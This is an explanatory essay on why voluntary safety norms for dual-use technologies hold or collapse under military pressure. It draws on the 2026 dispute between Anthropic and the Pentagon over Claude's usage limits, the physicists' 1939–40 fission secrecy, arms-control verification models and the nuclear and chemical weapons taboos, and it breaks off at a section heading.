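# Why voluntary safety norms for dangerous technologies persist or collapse under military pressure

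## What voluntary safety norms are and how military pressure reaches them

A voluntary safety norm is a limit that scientists or companies place on their own work with a dangerous technology, or that a state places on its own conduct, without being legally required to. Biologists have paused experiments they thought hazardous, physicists have withheld papers from journals, and artificial intelligence (AI) companies have told customers what they may not do with a model. Most of these technologies are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses, so an armed force may want what the norm rules out.

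In 2026 a dispute between the US Department of Defense and the AI company Anthropic reached the US courts. The department (also known as the Pentagon, and since September 2025 as the Department of War) wanted to use Anthropic's models for every lawful purpose, and Anthropic would not give up two limits on their use. The record of such disputes in AI is short, so most of the evidence comes from older technologies and should be applied to AI with some care. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and found that agreement on norms was a key theme in all four histories but that none was a perfect analogue.

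### Norms, laws and announcements

A voluntary norm, unlike a statute or a treaty, creates no legal duty. A government can prosecute someone who breaks a statute, and a state that ratifies a treaty owes compliance to the other parties. In *“Soft Law” Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Marchant (2019) uses the term soft law for codes of conduct, professional guidelines and similar instruments that governments cannot directly enforce. These instruments are weak because the "good guys" comply but the "bad guys" do not, the wording is often too vague for anyone to check compliance, and some codes exist mainly for show. Journals, insurers or grant funders can still enforce them indirectly by making compliance a condition of publication, coverage or funding.

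A limit is voluntary if nobody was obliged to adopt it, but it can acquire legal force later. Anthropic chose to restrict the military use of its models, and those restrictions became binding terms once the Pentagon signed a contract containing them.

Some scholars would not call one company's policy a norm. *Cybersecurity and the Concept of Norms* (Finnemore 2017) follows the standard academic definition of a norm as a collective expectation about how actors of a certain kind should behave, so announcing a rule does not create a norm. In Finnemore's example, the US government condemned commercial cyber-espionage, but a norm against it began to form only when China, Britain and other G20 countries signed on. Counting a single firm's limit as a norm is convenient for studying AI companies, but it hides a difference that matters under pressure. A customer can escape one firm's rule by changing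 supplier, which is harder to do when a whole profession shares the expectation.

Voluntary safety norms come in four main kinds:

- A moratorium is an agreed halt to a kind of work or test, for a fixed time or until stated conditions are met. In 1974 biologists halted certain experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different organisms) until they could meet to judge the risks.
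- A handling guideline lets work continue under precautions, like the rules for genetic engineering that came out of that meeting, at Asilomar in California in 1975.
- A restraint on publication lets scientists do the work but keeps the results from people who might misuse them, as American physicists did with uranium research in 1940.
- A use restriction is a supplier's rule, usually in a contract or usage policy, about what a customer may not do with its product, such as Anthropic's bans on using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

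### How the pressure arrives

Military pressure usually reaches a voluntary norm through purchasing, when a defence ministry becomes a customer and the norm becomes a contract term to negotiate. Anthropic signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Six months later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the department 180 days to include what Lawfare, a publication on national security law, describes as standard "any lawful use" language in all its AI contracts. This language lets the government use a model for any lawful purpose, whatever the supplier's own policy.

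Military pressure can take the form of persuasion, in which officials or colleagues tell the people who hold a norm that an enemy will do the forbidden thing anyway, or that a rule made in peacetime no longer fits. If the argument succeeds, those people give up the norm because they have changed their minds, so they don't have to break a promise they still believe in.

A state can also leave the norm in place and run a secret programme that the norm doesn't cover. The physicists who debated secrecy in New York had no control over those in Germany. According to the US government's official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, they had heard by April 1940 that a large section of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute in Berlin was now working on uranium.

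Excluding a company from government business is a harsher step than declining to buy from it. In March 2026 Hegseth issued a supply-chain risk designation against Anthropic. Such a designation is a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security, and it allows the Pentagon to exclude the supplier's products from defence work. According to an April court order reprinted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with the company. The restrictions also cover contractors who use Claude on Pentagon work. An appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September, a month after a judge in San Francisco found a separate designation unlawful. In late November the full appeals court had not yet decided whether to rehear the case, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought it probably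 would.

A government can also apply pressure through legal compulsion. The US Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government put its own orders first and, on some readings, compel a company to supply it. Bloomberg Law's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) reported that, before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to use the act to make Anthropic give up its restrictions. Compelling a company is hard to reconcile with excluding it, since a government has reason to compel a supplier only if it needs the product.

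### Four outcomes and two questions

A norm holds if the people who adopted it still observe it in its original scope after coming under pressure. A legislature or agency may instead absorb it into law by making it a binding rule, which Finnemore describes as a common aim of people who promote norms, though no guarantee of compliance. The people who adopted the norm may also narrow it, keeping a limit but reducing what it covers. Anthropic had done some of this before the dispute began. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the appeals court's opinion, notes that the company had loosened its terms for national security use and kept the two bans. Finally, the people who adopted the norm may drop it, or the military may bypass it. One outcome can lead to another, so a norm's classification may depend on the year in which it is assessed.

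Whether a voluntary norm has held also depends on which question one asks: did the company or profession keep its word, or did somebody else do the forbidden thing anyway? Suppose a firm refuses to let its model select targets, and the defence ministry buys a rival's model for the job. The firm has kept its promise and isn't to blame for its rival's decision, but calling the norm a success would exaggerate what it achieved, because the ministry still has its targeting system. A firm may also delete its promise and find that no army takes up the offer, because the technology does not yet work well enough. How much the two answers differ depends largely on substitutability, that is, how easily a military customer can get the same capability from another supplier or build it itself.

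### The physicists who withheld fission research

Most of these categories appear in the attempt by Leo Szilard and other physicists in 1939 and 1940 to keep research on nuclear fission from Germany. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reconstructs the episode from interviews and the participants' papers.

Szilard, a Hungarian who had fled Nazi persecution, had been thinking about nuclear chain reactions since 1933. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. British colleagues showed little enthusiasm for the idea. In January 1939, news spread that a uranium nucleus splits when a neutron hits it. If each split released more neutrons, those could split other nuclei, which made a bomb conceivable.

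Szilard, by then in New York, wanted to keep any such finding secret. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" Szilard recalled in *The Intellectual Migration* that Fermi thought the possibility remote and put it at ten per cent. Their colleague Isidor Rabi objected that ten per cent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it."

In March, physicists at Columbia detected the neutrons. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. A few days later, Szilard and Edward Teller pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi regarded publication as basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to go with the majority and arranged for the journal to delay publication.

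Support then grew quickly. Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft promised to back the plan in Britain. Niels Bohr, who was visiting from Copenhagen, doubted that anyone could keep such results from military experts but went along. A rival group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington promised to withhold future papers. John Tate, who edited the *Physical Review* and handled nearly all important American physics papers, also took part. To protect scientific credit, authors would still submit papers, which would establish who had found what first. They would also send manuscripts privately to cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark.

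The Paris group of Frédéric Joliot, Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski did not agree. They had already reported in *Nature* in mid-March that fission releases neutrons. Szilard had written to Joliot in February, but he said that a cable would follow if the Americans settled on anything, and none came for weeks. When a telegram went out at the end of March, the French called the proposal reasonable but too late, and then cabled that they would publish. Their next paper, in April, put the number of neutrons per fission between three and four (the true figure is about 2.5). It convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility, and led scientists in Germany to write to the education ministry and the War Office.

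*The Smyth Report* attributes Joliot's refusal to a letter that one American group had published before everyone had joined the pact. Weart, using the telegrams, traces the complaint to a press release about a different, harmless result, and finds that Joliot's group also had other reasons. Joliot believed in open science. The French needed to be first to raise money for nuclear power. They also found it hard to believe that everyone would keep to the pact when its only known backers were two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. After the French refused, George Pegram, who ran physics at Columbia, decided that the Americans should publish too.

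No armed force had pushed for this. When Fermi briefed the US Navy in March, the Navy only asked the physicists to keep it informed. In October an Army officer told them it was naive to think that a new explosive could do much for defence. The norm of 1939 therefore collapsed over credit, money and mistrust before any military pressure existed. Joliot broke no promise, because he had never made one, but German scientists still got the results.

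The war revived the plan. Scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission after September 1939, but those in the United States continued. In February 1940 Szilard wrote a paper on how to build a reactor from uranium and graphite, and asked the *Physical Review* to delay it. His motive was partly tactical. According to *The Intellectual Migration*, he meant to publish unless the government asked him not to and took some action on uranium. The government was slow to act, and at a meeting in April Admiral Harold Bowen suggested that the physicists impose on themselves whatever censorship they thought necessary.

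That spring Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made graphite a suitable material for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the measurement secret, but agreed when Pegram asked. The measurement may have been the most valuable secret of all. German scientists later measured carbon wrongly, gave up on it and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. How they would have used the American measurement is unknown, and Weart says only that publishing it might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

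Some sensitive work still leaked into print. In June 1940 the *Physical Review* published a letter from two Berkeley physicists on making neptunium, the first step towards plutonium. The two had not seen its connection to fission, and their letter drew protests from as far away as Britain. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, working through the National Research Council, had just begun asking journal editors to submit sensitive papers to a committee, which would advise them whether to publish. The arrangement was voluntary, and it worked. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley wrote to Breit that he would have opposed it six months earlier, but that the country was now "essentially on a war basis."

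Columbia received a $40,000 government contract in November 1940, and a year later the government had sixteen uranium projects worth about $300,000. Breit's committee soon had almost nothing to read, because most American physicists had gone into war work. TIME reported that the *Physical Review* had shrunk from two issues a month to one. Officials also began to decide who could know what. The chairman of the government's uranium committee at first wanted to leave Szilard and Fermi out of a meeting because he considered the subject secret.

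After the war, Congress wrote nuclear secrecy into law. The historian Alex Wellerstein, quoted in Science for the People, writes that the scientists' self-censorship "morphed, surprisingly quickly, into a system of government control over scientific publication". According to a note on Wellerstein's book from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), the new legal category of "restricted data" served to protect the American nuclear monopoly. Secrecy had outlasted Szilard's original purpose, which was to keep a bomb from Hitler.

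The physicists dropped the norm of secrecy in 1939, kept it in 1940 and saw it absorbed into law by 1946. This is a lenient test of whether a norm can survive military pressure. Physicists were only expected to keep quiet, which the armed forces also wanted once they took an interest, and the norm never forbade anyone to build a bomb.

Cases are harder when the military wants what the norm forbids. There are three rival explanations of how these cases end. The first is that the outcome depends on military usefulness, so a norm lasts only where the forbidden thing offers armed forces little that they cannot get in another way. The second, which draws on Finnemore and Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), is that the outcome depends on stigma, routine and law, so a norm can outlast military demand once breaking it has become shameful, unfamiliar or illegal. The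 third is that the outcome depends on the supplier's bargaining position, so a company or profession can keep its limits if the military cannot easily replace or punish it.

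## The view that military usefulness decides

The simplest explanation is that a technology's military usefulness decides whether limits on it last. Armed forces respect a limit if breaking it would gain them little, or if they can check that their rivals respect it too. Otherwise they break it or find a way round it. Most of the evidence comes from arms control between states. It is also relevant to limits set by scientists and companies, because a government that abandons treaties it signed is unlikely to respect limits set by others.

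Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager put the case most strongly in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (2024). They know of no clear case in which major powers held back from developing a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. They also doubt that professions can govern themselves once the rewards for doing harm outweigh the disapproval of colleagues. A profession punishes its members through their careers and reputations, so it has little hold over a scientist whose career is in a weapons laboratory.

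### Which weapon bans held

The idea is old. Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, quotes the American naval officer Alfred Mahan's 1899 remark that people had always called new weapons barbarous and that armed forces had eventually adopted them anyway. Watts, a law professor, reviews the history of weapons law from poison and the crossbow to nuclear weapons and identifies six features that affect whether states will accept limits on a weapon: effectiveness, novelty, deployment, medical compatibility, disruptiveness and notoriety.

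States resist limits on weapons that are effective, that they have already built into their operations, or that cause wounds military hospitals can treat. Weapons that are notorious among the public are easier to ban. Powerful states often try to ban weapons that would disrupt the existing order, but they rarely succeed. The record on new weapons is mixed, since states sought early rules for aerial bombardment but resisted them for submarines.

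Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, combined this list with a similar one by the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, and reduced both to whether states want a limit and whether a limit is feasible. Whether states want a limit depends on a weapon's military value compared with its "perceived horribleness". Feasibility depends on how clear the rule is, whether armies can obey it in practice, whether states can verify that others obey it, and how many states have to agree.

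Scharre and Lamberth rank military value first among these factors. States gave up bullets that leave glass in the body because the glass makes wounds harder to treat without making the bullet better at stopping a soldier. States also agreed to limit submarine warfare and the bombing of cities. They held back at first, but the restraint didn't last because the limits were hard to obey given how submarines and aircraft fought. Scharre and Lamberth add that fear of enemy reprisal restrains armies in the heat of war, while international condemnation does not. Most successful bans cover weapons that aren't very effective, but Scharre and Lamberth think it too simple to say that states can never ban a weapon with military value.

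### When cheating pays

Two rivals may both be better off with a limit, and each may still be tempted to break it in secret. A small model shows when the temptation wins. Let G be what a state gains from a breach that nobody detects, L what it loses if it is caught, and d the chance of detection. A breach pays when

(1 − d)G > dL

which is the same as saying that d is below G/(G + L).

In an invented example where G is 10 and L is 30, the threshold is 10/40, so a breach is worthwhile only while the chance of detection is below 0.25. If L is only 5, the threshold rises to 10/15, or about 0.67, and inspectors must catch two breaches in three instead of one in four. If L stays at 5 but G falls to 1 because the weapon is nearly useless, the threshold drops to about 0.17, and even poor monitoring is enough. A limit can therefore survive because the forbidden weapon is worth little, because detection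 is likely, or because punishment is severe.

The model assumes that a cheat who is caught loses the gain, but some cheats keep it. The French physicists who published on fission in 1939 kept the credit for their results, whatever Szilard thought of them. Likewise, a state that finishes a weapon before anyone notices still has it when others find out.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, allow for this. In their model one state may arm and the other may respond, by arming too or by going to war. In each period the first state can pay a cost k to try to arm. The attempt succeeds with probability λ, and everyone then learns of it. If it fails, the other state detects it with probability τ. A deal saves both sides the costs of arming and conflict, and this saving, S, is the most that the other state can offer as a reward for compliance. A deal without inspections is possible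 if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

Here W is what the first state can expect once it is armed, V is what it gets if the deal breaks down, and δ is a discount factor, since both states value the future a little less than the present. The left side is the reward a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain, less the cost of trying. The faster a state can arm, and the more the weapon would shift the balance of power, the closer the monitoring has to be. For example, it takes less monitoring to hold a skilled nuclear state to a hundred warheads than to none, because a few secret warheads matter less to a state that already has a hundred.

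### Why inspection may not be the answer

Coe and Vaynman argue that countries usually don't let arms inspectors in because monitoring good enough to reassure one side may expose the other. An inspector who checks a base for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. A deal therefore needs enough transparency to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather use what it has learned than keep the deal. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions. If fear of secret cheating were the only obstacle to arms control, countries could use inspections to save much of what they spend on their armed forces, which was about $2.7 trillion in 2016.

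Iraq in the 1990s is their clearest example. To be sure that Saddam Hussein had given up weapons of mass destruction, inspectors needed access to the presidential palaces and to the Special Security Office, which was responsible for hiding the weapons programmes. The same office protected Saddam, whom the United States was trying to have overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed visits to these sites, and senior American officials took this as evidence of hidden weapons, although Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996.

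Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft or armies. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could monitor construction. Nobody could easily tell a civilian aircraft factory from a military one without going inside, and Britain did not want inspections. The head of its navy ministry worried that inspectors would see "the bareness of the cupboard" and that France would then stop believing Britain's promise to protect it.

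The trade-off can also ease. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites anywhere, at any time, then decided it could not accept the same inspections itself. In the second round of talks, negotiators settled on narrower inspections. At one missile factory, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was the banned type without revealing the design of the others. In 1987 the two sides signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which eliminated a whole class of missiles.

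That treaty counts against the simple claim that states only give up what they don't need. In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspections gave away no military secrets, states would always reach a deal, however great the temptation to cheat, and very useful weapons would be no harder to limit than useless ones. The treaty still fits the narrower claim by Emery-Xu and colleagues about technologies without a substitute, because both superpowers kept their long-range missiles.

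Coe and Vaynman also assume that the state wants to arm, and set aside the opposite case as uninteresting. Their work therefore supports the claim about monitoring but provides little evidence on whether states readily give up weapons of low value. It does help explain why inspections are so uncommon. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), only two major agreements outside the nuclear field have required verification since the Second World War: the Chemical Weapons Convention and a treaty on conventional forces in Europe that its members have since abandoned.

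### Telling military from civilian use

Some technologies are much harder to monitor than others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, so dual use alone can't explain why states manage to limit some weapons and not others. They propose an explanation based on two features that vary between technologies.

The first feature is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, whether its military and civilian versions are developed differently, how quickly someone could convert one version into the other, and how armed forces deploy it. If the two uses are hard to tell apart, inspectors have to look more closely. The second is integration, or how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. If both use it widely,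 inspectors will see more that has nothing to do with the agreement. An inspector looking for armed drones at a factory could also learn about the power systems of every other drone made there.

Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 weapon technologies, some of them in more than one period, and compared the results with the history of arms control.

| | Used narrowly | Used widely |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since 1970, early satellites. The superpowers reached agreements with few difficulties over dual use. | Warships, aircraft, artillery. States reached many agreements, relying on their own intelligence or on restricted inspections. |
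| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear and chemical technology. States reached agreements by narrowing their scope or accepting intrusive inspections. | Cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology, space technology since 1970. States reached almost no agreements. |

They call the bottom right corner the "dead zone". The Biological Weapons Convention is the only agreement there, and it has serious verification problems. Space technology moved into the dead zone as satellites became more versatile, and the superpowers then failed three times to agree on limits to anti-satellite weapons.

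Nuclear power is the opposite case. A plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors need close access. But inspecting the plant reveals little about a country's armed forces. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use international inspectors to steal industrial secrets. They did not raise concerns about secrets outside the nuclear programme, and they saw that inspections would reassure Moscow.

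The two articles disagree about why the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but succeeded in limiting missiles in the 1970s. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe argue that American satellites could already find the main Soviet launch sites in 1962, but analysts could not tell space rockets from missiles, because both used the same boosters and launch pads. By 1971 the Soviet Union was putting its missiles in silos and building larger, distinct rockets for space, and the Americans soon stopped asking for inspections. If Vaynman and Volpe are right, the way armed forces deploy a technology can make it easier to limit.

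Good monitoring does not guarantee a treaty, however. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that rivals must first be open to a deal, and New Books Network's summary of Vaynman's book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) suggests that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can create an opening. Treaties with good monitoring can also lapse. New START, which capped American and Russian nuclear warheads and included inspections, expired in February 2026.

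### Safety promises in a commercial race

Companies compete for markets, so their promises need a different model. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models pairs of developers racing to dominate a field of AI. In each round, a developer works either safely or unsafely. Safe work costs c and moves the developer forward at speed 1, while unsafe work costs nothing and moves it forward at a higher speed, s. The two also share a small market benefit, b, each round in proportion to their speeds. The first to complete W development steps wins a large prize, B, which they split if they finish together. With probability p, a developer that worked unsafely suffers a disaster and loses everything.

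If the prize is much larger than the other payoffs, there are two important thresholds for p, the probability that an unsafe developer loses its winnings. Two unsafe developers finish s times as fast as two safe ones, so they do better as a pair when s(1 − p) is greater than 1, which means p is below 1 − 1/s. But a single developer that thinks its rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe has more reason to take risks, since it might win the whole prize. It prefers unsafe work until p reaches 1 − 1/(3s). Han and colleagues set s at 1.5 in most of their simulations, which puts the thresholds at about 0.33 and 0.78. Between these values, the developers face a dilemma because both would be better off working safely, but each is tempted not to.

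Han and colleagues then let developers make a mutual promise to work safely. The promise takes effect only if both make it, and a developer can follow one of five strategies:

- promise, and work safely if the other promises too;
- do the same, and also punish a partner who breaks the promise;
- promise, and work unsafely anyway;
- refuse to promise, and work unsafely;
- refuse to promise, and work safely.

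Punishment slows both the offender and the punisher. In another version, an outside institution punishes offenders. Developers tend to copy the strategies that earn the most.

Developers gain most from promising in the lower part of the dilemma range, where those who promise and punish come to dominate. They work safely with each other and unsafely against anyone who refuses to promise, so a refuser gets no head start. Developers do better by refusing and taking risks when the risk of disaster is low, and they work safely without any promise when it is high. If punishing others sets the punisher back too much, some developers promise and cheat.

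The result is encouraging for voluntary commitments, but it depends on conditions that are often missing. It assumes that a developer always knows whether its partner broke the promise, which removes the problem of detection. The payoffs also count only what happens to the developers, not the harm a disaster would do to others.

Most importantly, the model doesn't include a state that wants to buy what the promise forbids. Such a customer could increase the earnings of a developer that refuses to promise. It could also punish developers for keeping their promises. In the model, sanctions fall on developers that break their promises, whereas the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic fell on a company that had refused to give up its limits.

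### Can usefulness be measured in advance?

The main objection to this view is that people often infer a weapon's usefulness from whether it was used. The explanation then fits either outcome, so it cannot show why one happened and not the other. For example, they conclude that gas was not useful enough because European armies did not use it on the battlefield against each other in the Second World War, but they would have concluded that it was useful enough if those armies had used it.

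The reply is that researchers can measure a weapon's usefulness before they know whether the norm held. They can check whether military doctrine calls for the weapon and for what purpose, how much the government budgets for it, whether troops train with it, and whether units already have it. Watts's deployment criterion is partly a measure of this kind.

For AI, some of this evidence predates the dispute with Anthropic. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe a 2022 Pentagon strategy for linking all the armed services' information and command systems, with AI central to making sense of incoming data. By 2024 defence contractors had partnered with leading AI companies. But in 2025 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, was still recommending that the Pentagon create a framework to guide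 its investments in the programme and measure progress. Budgets and doctrine show what officials expect from a technology, which may differ from what it delivers.

Doctrine and budgets also don't fully separate this view from its rivals. An army that considers a weapon shameful may never write it into doctrine or pay for it, so a low budget could mean that the army finds the weapon either useless or shameful. Cases where an army has bought a weapon and trained with it, but still does not use it, are more telling.

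### What the view predicts for AI

Nearly everyone in this literature expects broad limits on military AI to fail. Scharre and Lamberth think a ban on all military uses is probably infeasible, though states might agree to limit particular ones. A later version of their argument, CNAS's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), compares AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine. In *Autonomous weapons* (2016), Watts found that some features of these weapons favored regulation and others worked against it, but judged that states were unlikely to accept specific rules soon, mainly because nobody knew how effective the weapons would be.

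Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone because military and civilian systems look alike from outside, and an inspector who could examine a model closely enough to tell them apart might also learn about much else that depends on it. They are extrapolating, since their 24 cases exclude technologies that only enable or improve other weapons, as AI mostly does. Fujimoto and Benz reach a similar conclusion about monitoring. Nuclear inspectors could tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one by measuring neutrons, but no comparable test exists for AI. Research into the inner workings of models has not yet produced evidence that all experts would accept.

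Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states should limit what armed forces do with AI rather than what AI they possess. Outsiders can sometimes observe an attack even when they cannot inspect the software behind it, but they can respond only after the damage is done.

Company limits look even weaker on this view, because they aren't reciprocal. A treaty gives each army some assurance about what its enemy will do. Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare binds one American supplier and its customers, and no foreign army has promised anything in return, so the Pentagon would be accepting a limit without that assurance.

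If this view is right, company limits will last on uses that armed forces don't much want and collapse on uses already in their doctrine and budgets, such as analysing intelligence. Limits will also weaken as models improve. A promise not to let a model choose targets is easy to keep while the model chooses them badly, so the early years of such a promise are a poor test of whether it will last. It would count against the view if a company's limit held for years on something that an army badly wanted, couldn't get elsewhere and couldn't verify that its rivals had given up.

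## The view that stigma, routine and law decide

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of armed forces buying and training with a weapon but not using it. The United States built its defence strategy around them after 1948, and its forces were ready to fire them, but it has not used one in war since August 1945. Some political scientists conclude that this non-use depends on stigma, routine and law as well as military usefulness.

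### How a weapon becomes taboo

In *The Nuclear Taboo*, Tannenwald (1999) describes a taboo as an especially forceful prohibition on something a society considers dangerous. The nuclear taboo is the shared belief that using nuclear weapons is wrong. This belief has to be defined separately from the non-use it is meant to explain, or the theory would be circular.

Tannenwald therefore looked at what American officials said when they considered using the bomb. Officials who cared only about costs and benefits would have discussed targets, stockpiles and the risk of a wider war. If there was a taboo, some would also have said that using the bomb was wrong in itself, or complained that other people thought so. She also asked whether supporters or opponents of using it had to justify their position.

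In 1945 the few officials with doubts about the bomb were the ones who had to make a case. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, later wrote that the bomb had seemed "as legitimate as any other" explosive weapon. Five years later, in the Korean War, officials hesitated to use it even though American forces were close to defeat and the Soviet Union could do little to threaten the United States. A State Department official warned that world opinion would react far worse to an atomic attack than to a conventional one with the same military results, because the bomb had the status of "a peculiar monster". When President Truman let slip that the United States was considering using it, the British prime minister rushed to Washington. By the Vietnam War, American leaders gave little serious thought to nuclear weapons, and in the 1991 Gulf War they effectively ruled them out.

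As well as restraining use, a taboo of this kind sorts weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones, which can draw attention away from the harm that the acceptable ones do. It can also grow without official support. Tannenwald, in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, attributes the nuclear taboo partly to a worldwide grassroots movement, and American governments resisted the taboo for decades.

The taboo on chemical weapons arose partly by chance. Price and Tannenwald, in *Norms and Deterrence*, trace it to a conference at The Hague in 1899, where delegates banned shells filled with asphyxiating gas before anyone had developed them. The delegates agreed largely because they thought the ban unimportant. Armies broke it in the First World War, but diplomats could later present new bans as confirming an old rule. The chemical industry unintentionally strengthened the taboo when it frightened the public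 by exaggerating the danger of gas to win tariffs.

In the 1920s an American senator, David Reed, could openly argue that gas was kinder than bayonets and shrapnel. By the 1980s even Iraq, which used gas against Iran, did not defend it this way. It admitted the use only in the last year of the war, and said that it supported the general rule. Price (2013) saw the same pattern in Syria, where both sides denied using chemical weapons and so reinforced the view that no legitimate government would use them. Long disuse also had an effect. According to BackStory's *Rules of Engagement*, a history programme that interviewed Price, people became used to images of civilians killed by bombs but never to images of civilians choking on gas.

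The taboo did not protect everyone equally. The Hague ban applied only to wars between states that had signed it. Italy defended its use of gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s by claiming that Ethiopians were not civilised.

### Does fear of retaliation explain the taboos?

Realists, who explain what states do by power and self-interest, reply that states did not use nuclear or chemical weapons because they feared retaliation in kind, and that calling this restraint a "taboo" makes it sound more principled than it was.

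Fear of retaliation can't explain restraint towards enemies who could not retaliate in kind. The United States did not use nuclear weapons against North Vietnam or Iraq, and Britain did not use them against Argentina in 1982, though none of these enemies had nuclear weapons. Nor did the United States use gas against Japanese troops dug into caves on the Pacific islands, although Price and Tannenwald judge that it would have worked very well and that there was no threat of retaliation. They also ask why armies should have feared retaliation with gas more than retaliation with firebombs, which the armies went on using. Fear of retaliation may have restrained governments, but they feared some kinds of retaliation more than others partly because of stigma.

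Realists can cite other practical reasons for not using nuclear weapons. During the Korean War, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff thought they had too few atomic bombs to spare, saw few good targets, and worried that a disappointing result would make the bomb less frightening elsewhere. Tannenwald accepts that such reasons mattered and claims only that the overall pattern can't be explained without the taboo. Her best evidence comes from officials who resented the taboo and wanted to get rid of it, since they had no motive to invent it.

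Surveys give the sceptics some support. *Atomic Aversion*, a survey experiment, found that Americans have only a weak aversion to using nuclear weapons, and that it depends largely on how useful the weapons would be. The experiment didn't measure the views of generals or allied governments, and in 1950 American officials worried a great deal about opinion in Europe and Asia. But the result suggests that a president who wanted to use a nuclear weapon would meet less resistance at home than the word "taboo" implies.

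Nobody knows whether the nuclear taboo would survive a war in which a nuclear power's existence was at stake. The United States has never been in that position, as Price and Tannenwald acknowledge. The history does support the claim that stigma makes a breach more damaging to the state that commits it, and can be enough to prevent one when the military gain is real but not vital. Much of what defence ministries want from AI companies in peacetime probably offers gains of that kind.

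### Habits of fighting

Legro (1997), in *Which Norms Matter*, doubted that the strength of a rule mattered most. He compared restraints in the Second World War on submarine attacks against merchant ships, on bombing civilians and on using gas. He judged the strength of each rule by how specific it was, how long it had lasted and how widely states accepted it. The submarine rules rated as strong, since the major naval powers had agreed to clear wording in the 1930s. Yet those rules collapsed early in the war, while the rules against gas held.

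Legro's explanation is organisational culture, meaning the way of fighting that a military service prefers and plans for. The German navy valued submarine raids on trade and soon dropped the limits on them. The British navy planned around battleships, gave submarines a minor role and kept to the limits for longer. Britain's air force had built its identity around bombing the enemy's homeland. Gas did not fit any major army's preferred way of fighting, so few officers pressed to use it.

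This is a problem for anyone who thinks that a clear and popular rule is enough, but less so for the taboo theorists, because military culture also has causes. Price and Tannenwald argue that stigma and law helped to keep gas from becoming a standard weapon, which left armies unprepared to use it in 1939. A rule may therefore have most of its effect years before a war, by preventing a habit from forming, and little effect when a commander is tempted to use the weapon. If so, an early rule has a better chance than one adopted after an army has built a technology into its plans, which fits Watts's finding that states resist limits on weapons they have already deployed.

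### Where self-imposed limits usually stop

Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life of a norm into three stages. In the first, committed people called norm entrepreneurs try to persuade others. If they win over a critical mass, the second stage, called the cascade, begins, and others quickly adopt the norm because they want to look legitimate, fit in or think well of themselves. In the third stage, people take the norm for granted and stop debating it.

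Votes for women followed this path. The campaign began in 1848 and had won twenty states by 1930, and about 48 more followed in the next twenty years. The turning point rarely comes before a third of all states have adopted the norm. Some states are also critical because the norm can't achieve its purpose without them.

Many norms never get beyond the first stage, and most limits that scientists or companies set for themselves probably stop there. Szilard's 1939 plan for secrecy stopped there because one critical group, the physicists in Paris, did not join. A usage policy that one AI company writes for itself is at an even earlier point, since no other company has to join. Finnemore and Sikkink also observe that most norms need to be built into formal rules or organisations before they spread, because these settle what counts as a breach and who responds. The fission norm gained an organisation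 of this kind in 1940, when Breit's committee began to review papers.

### How norms weaken

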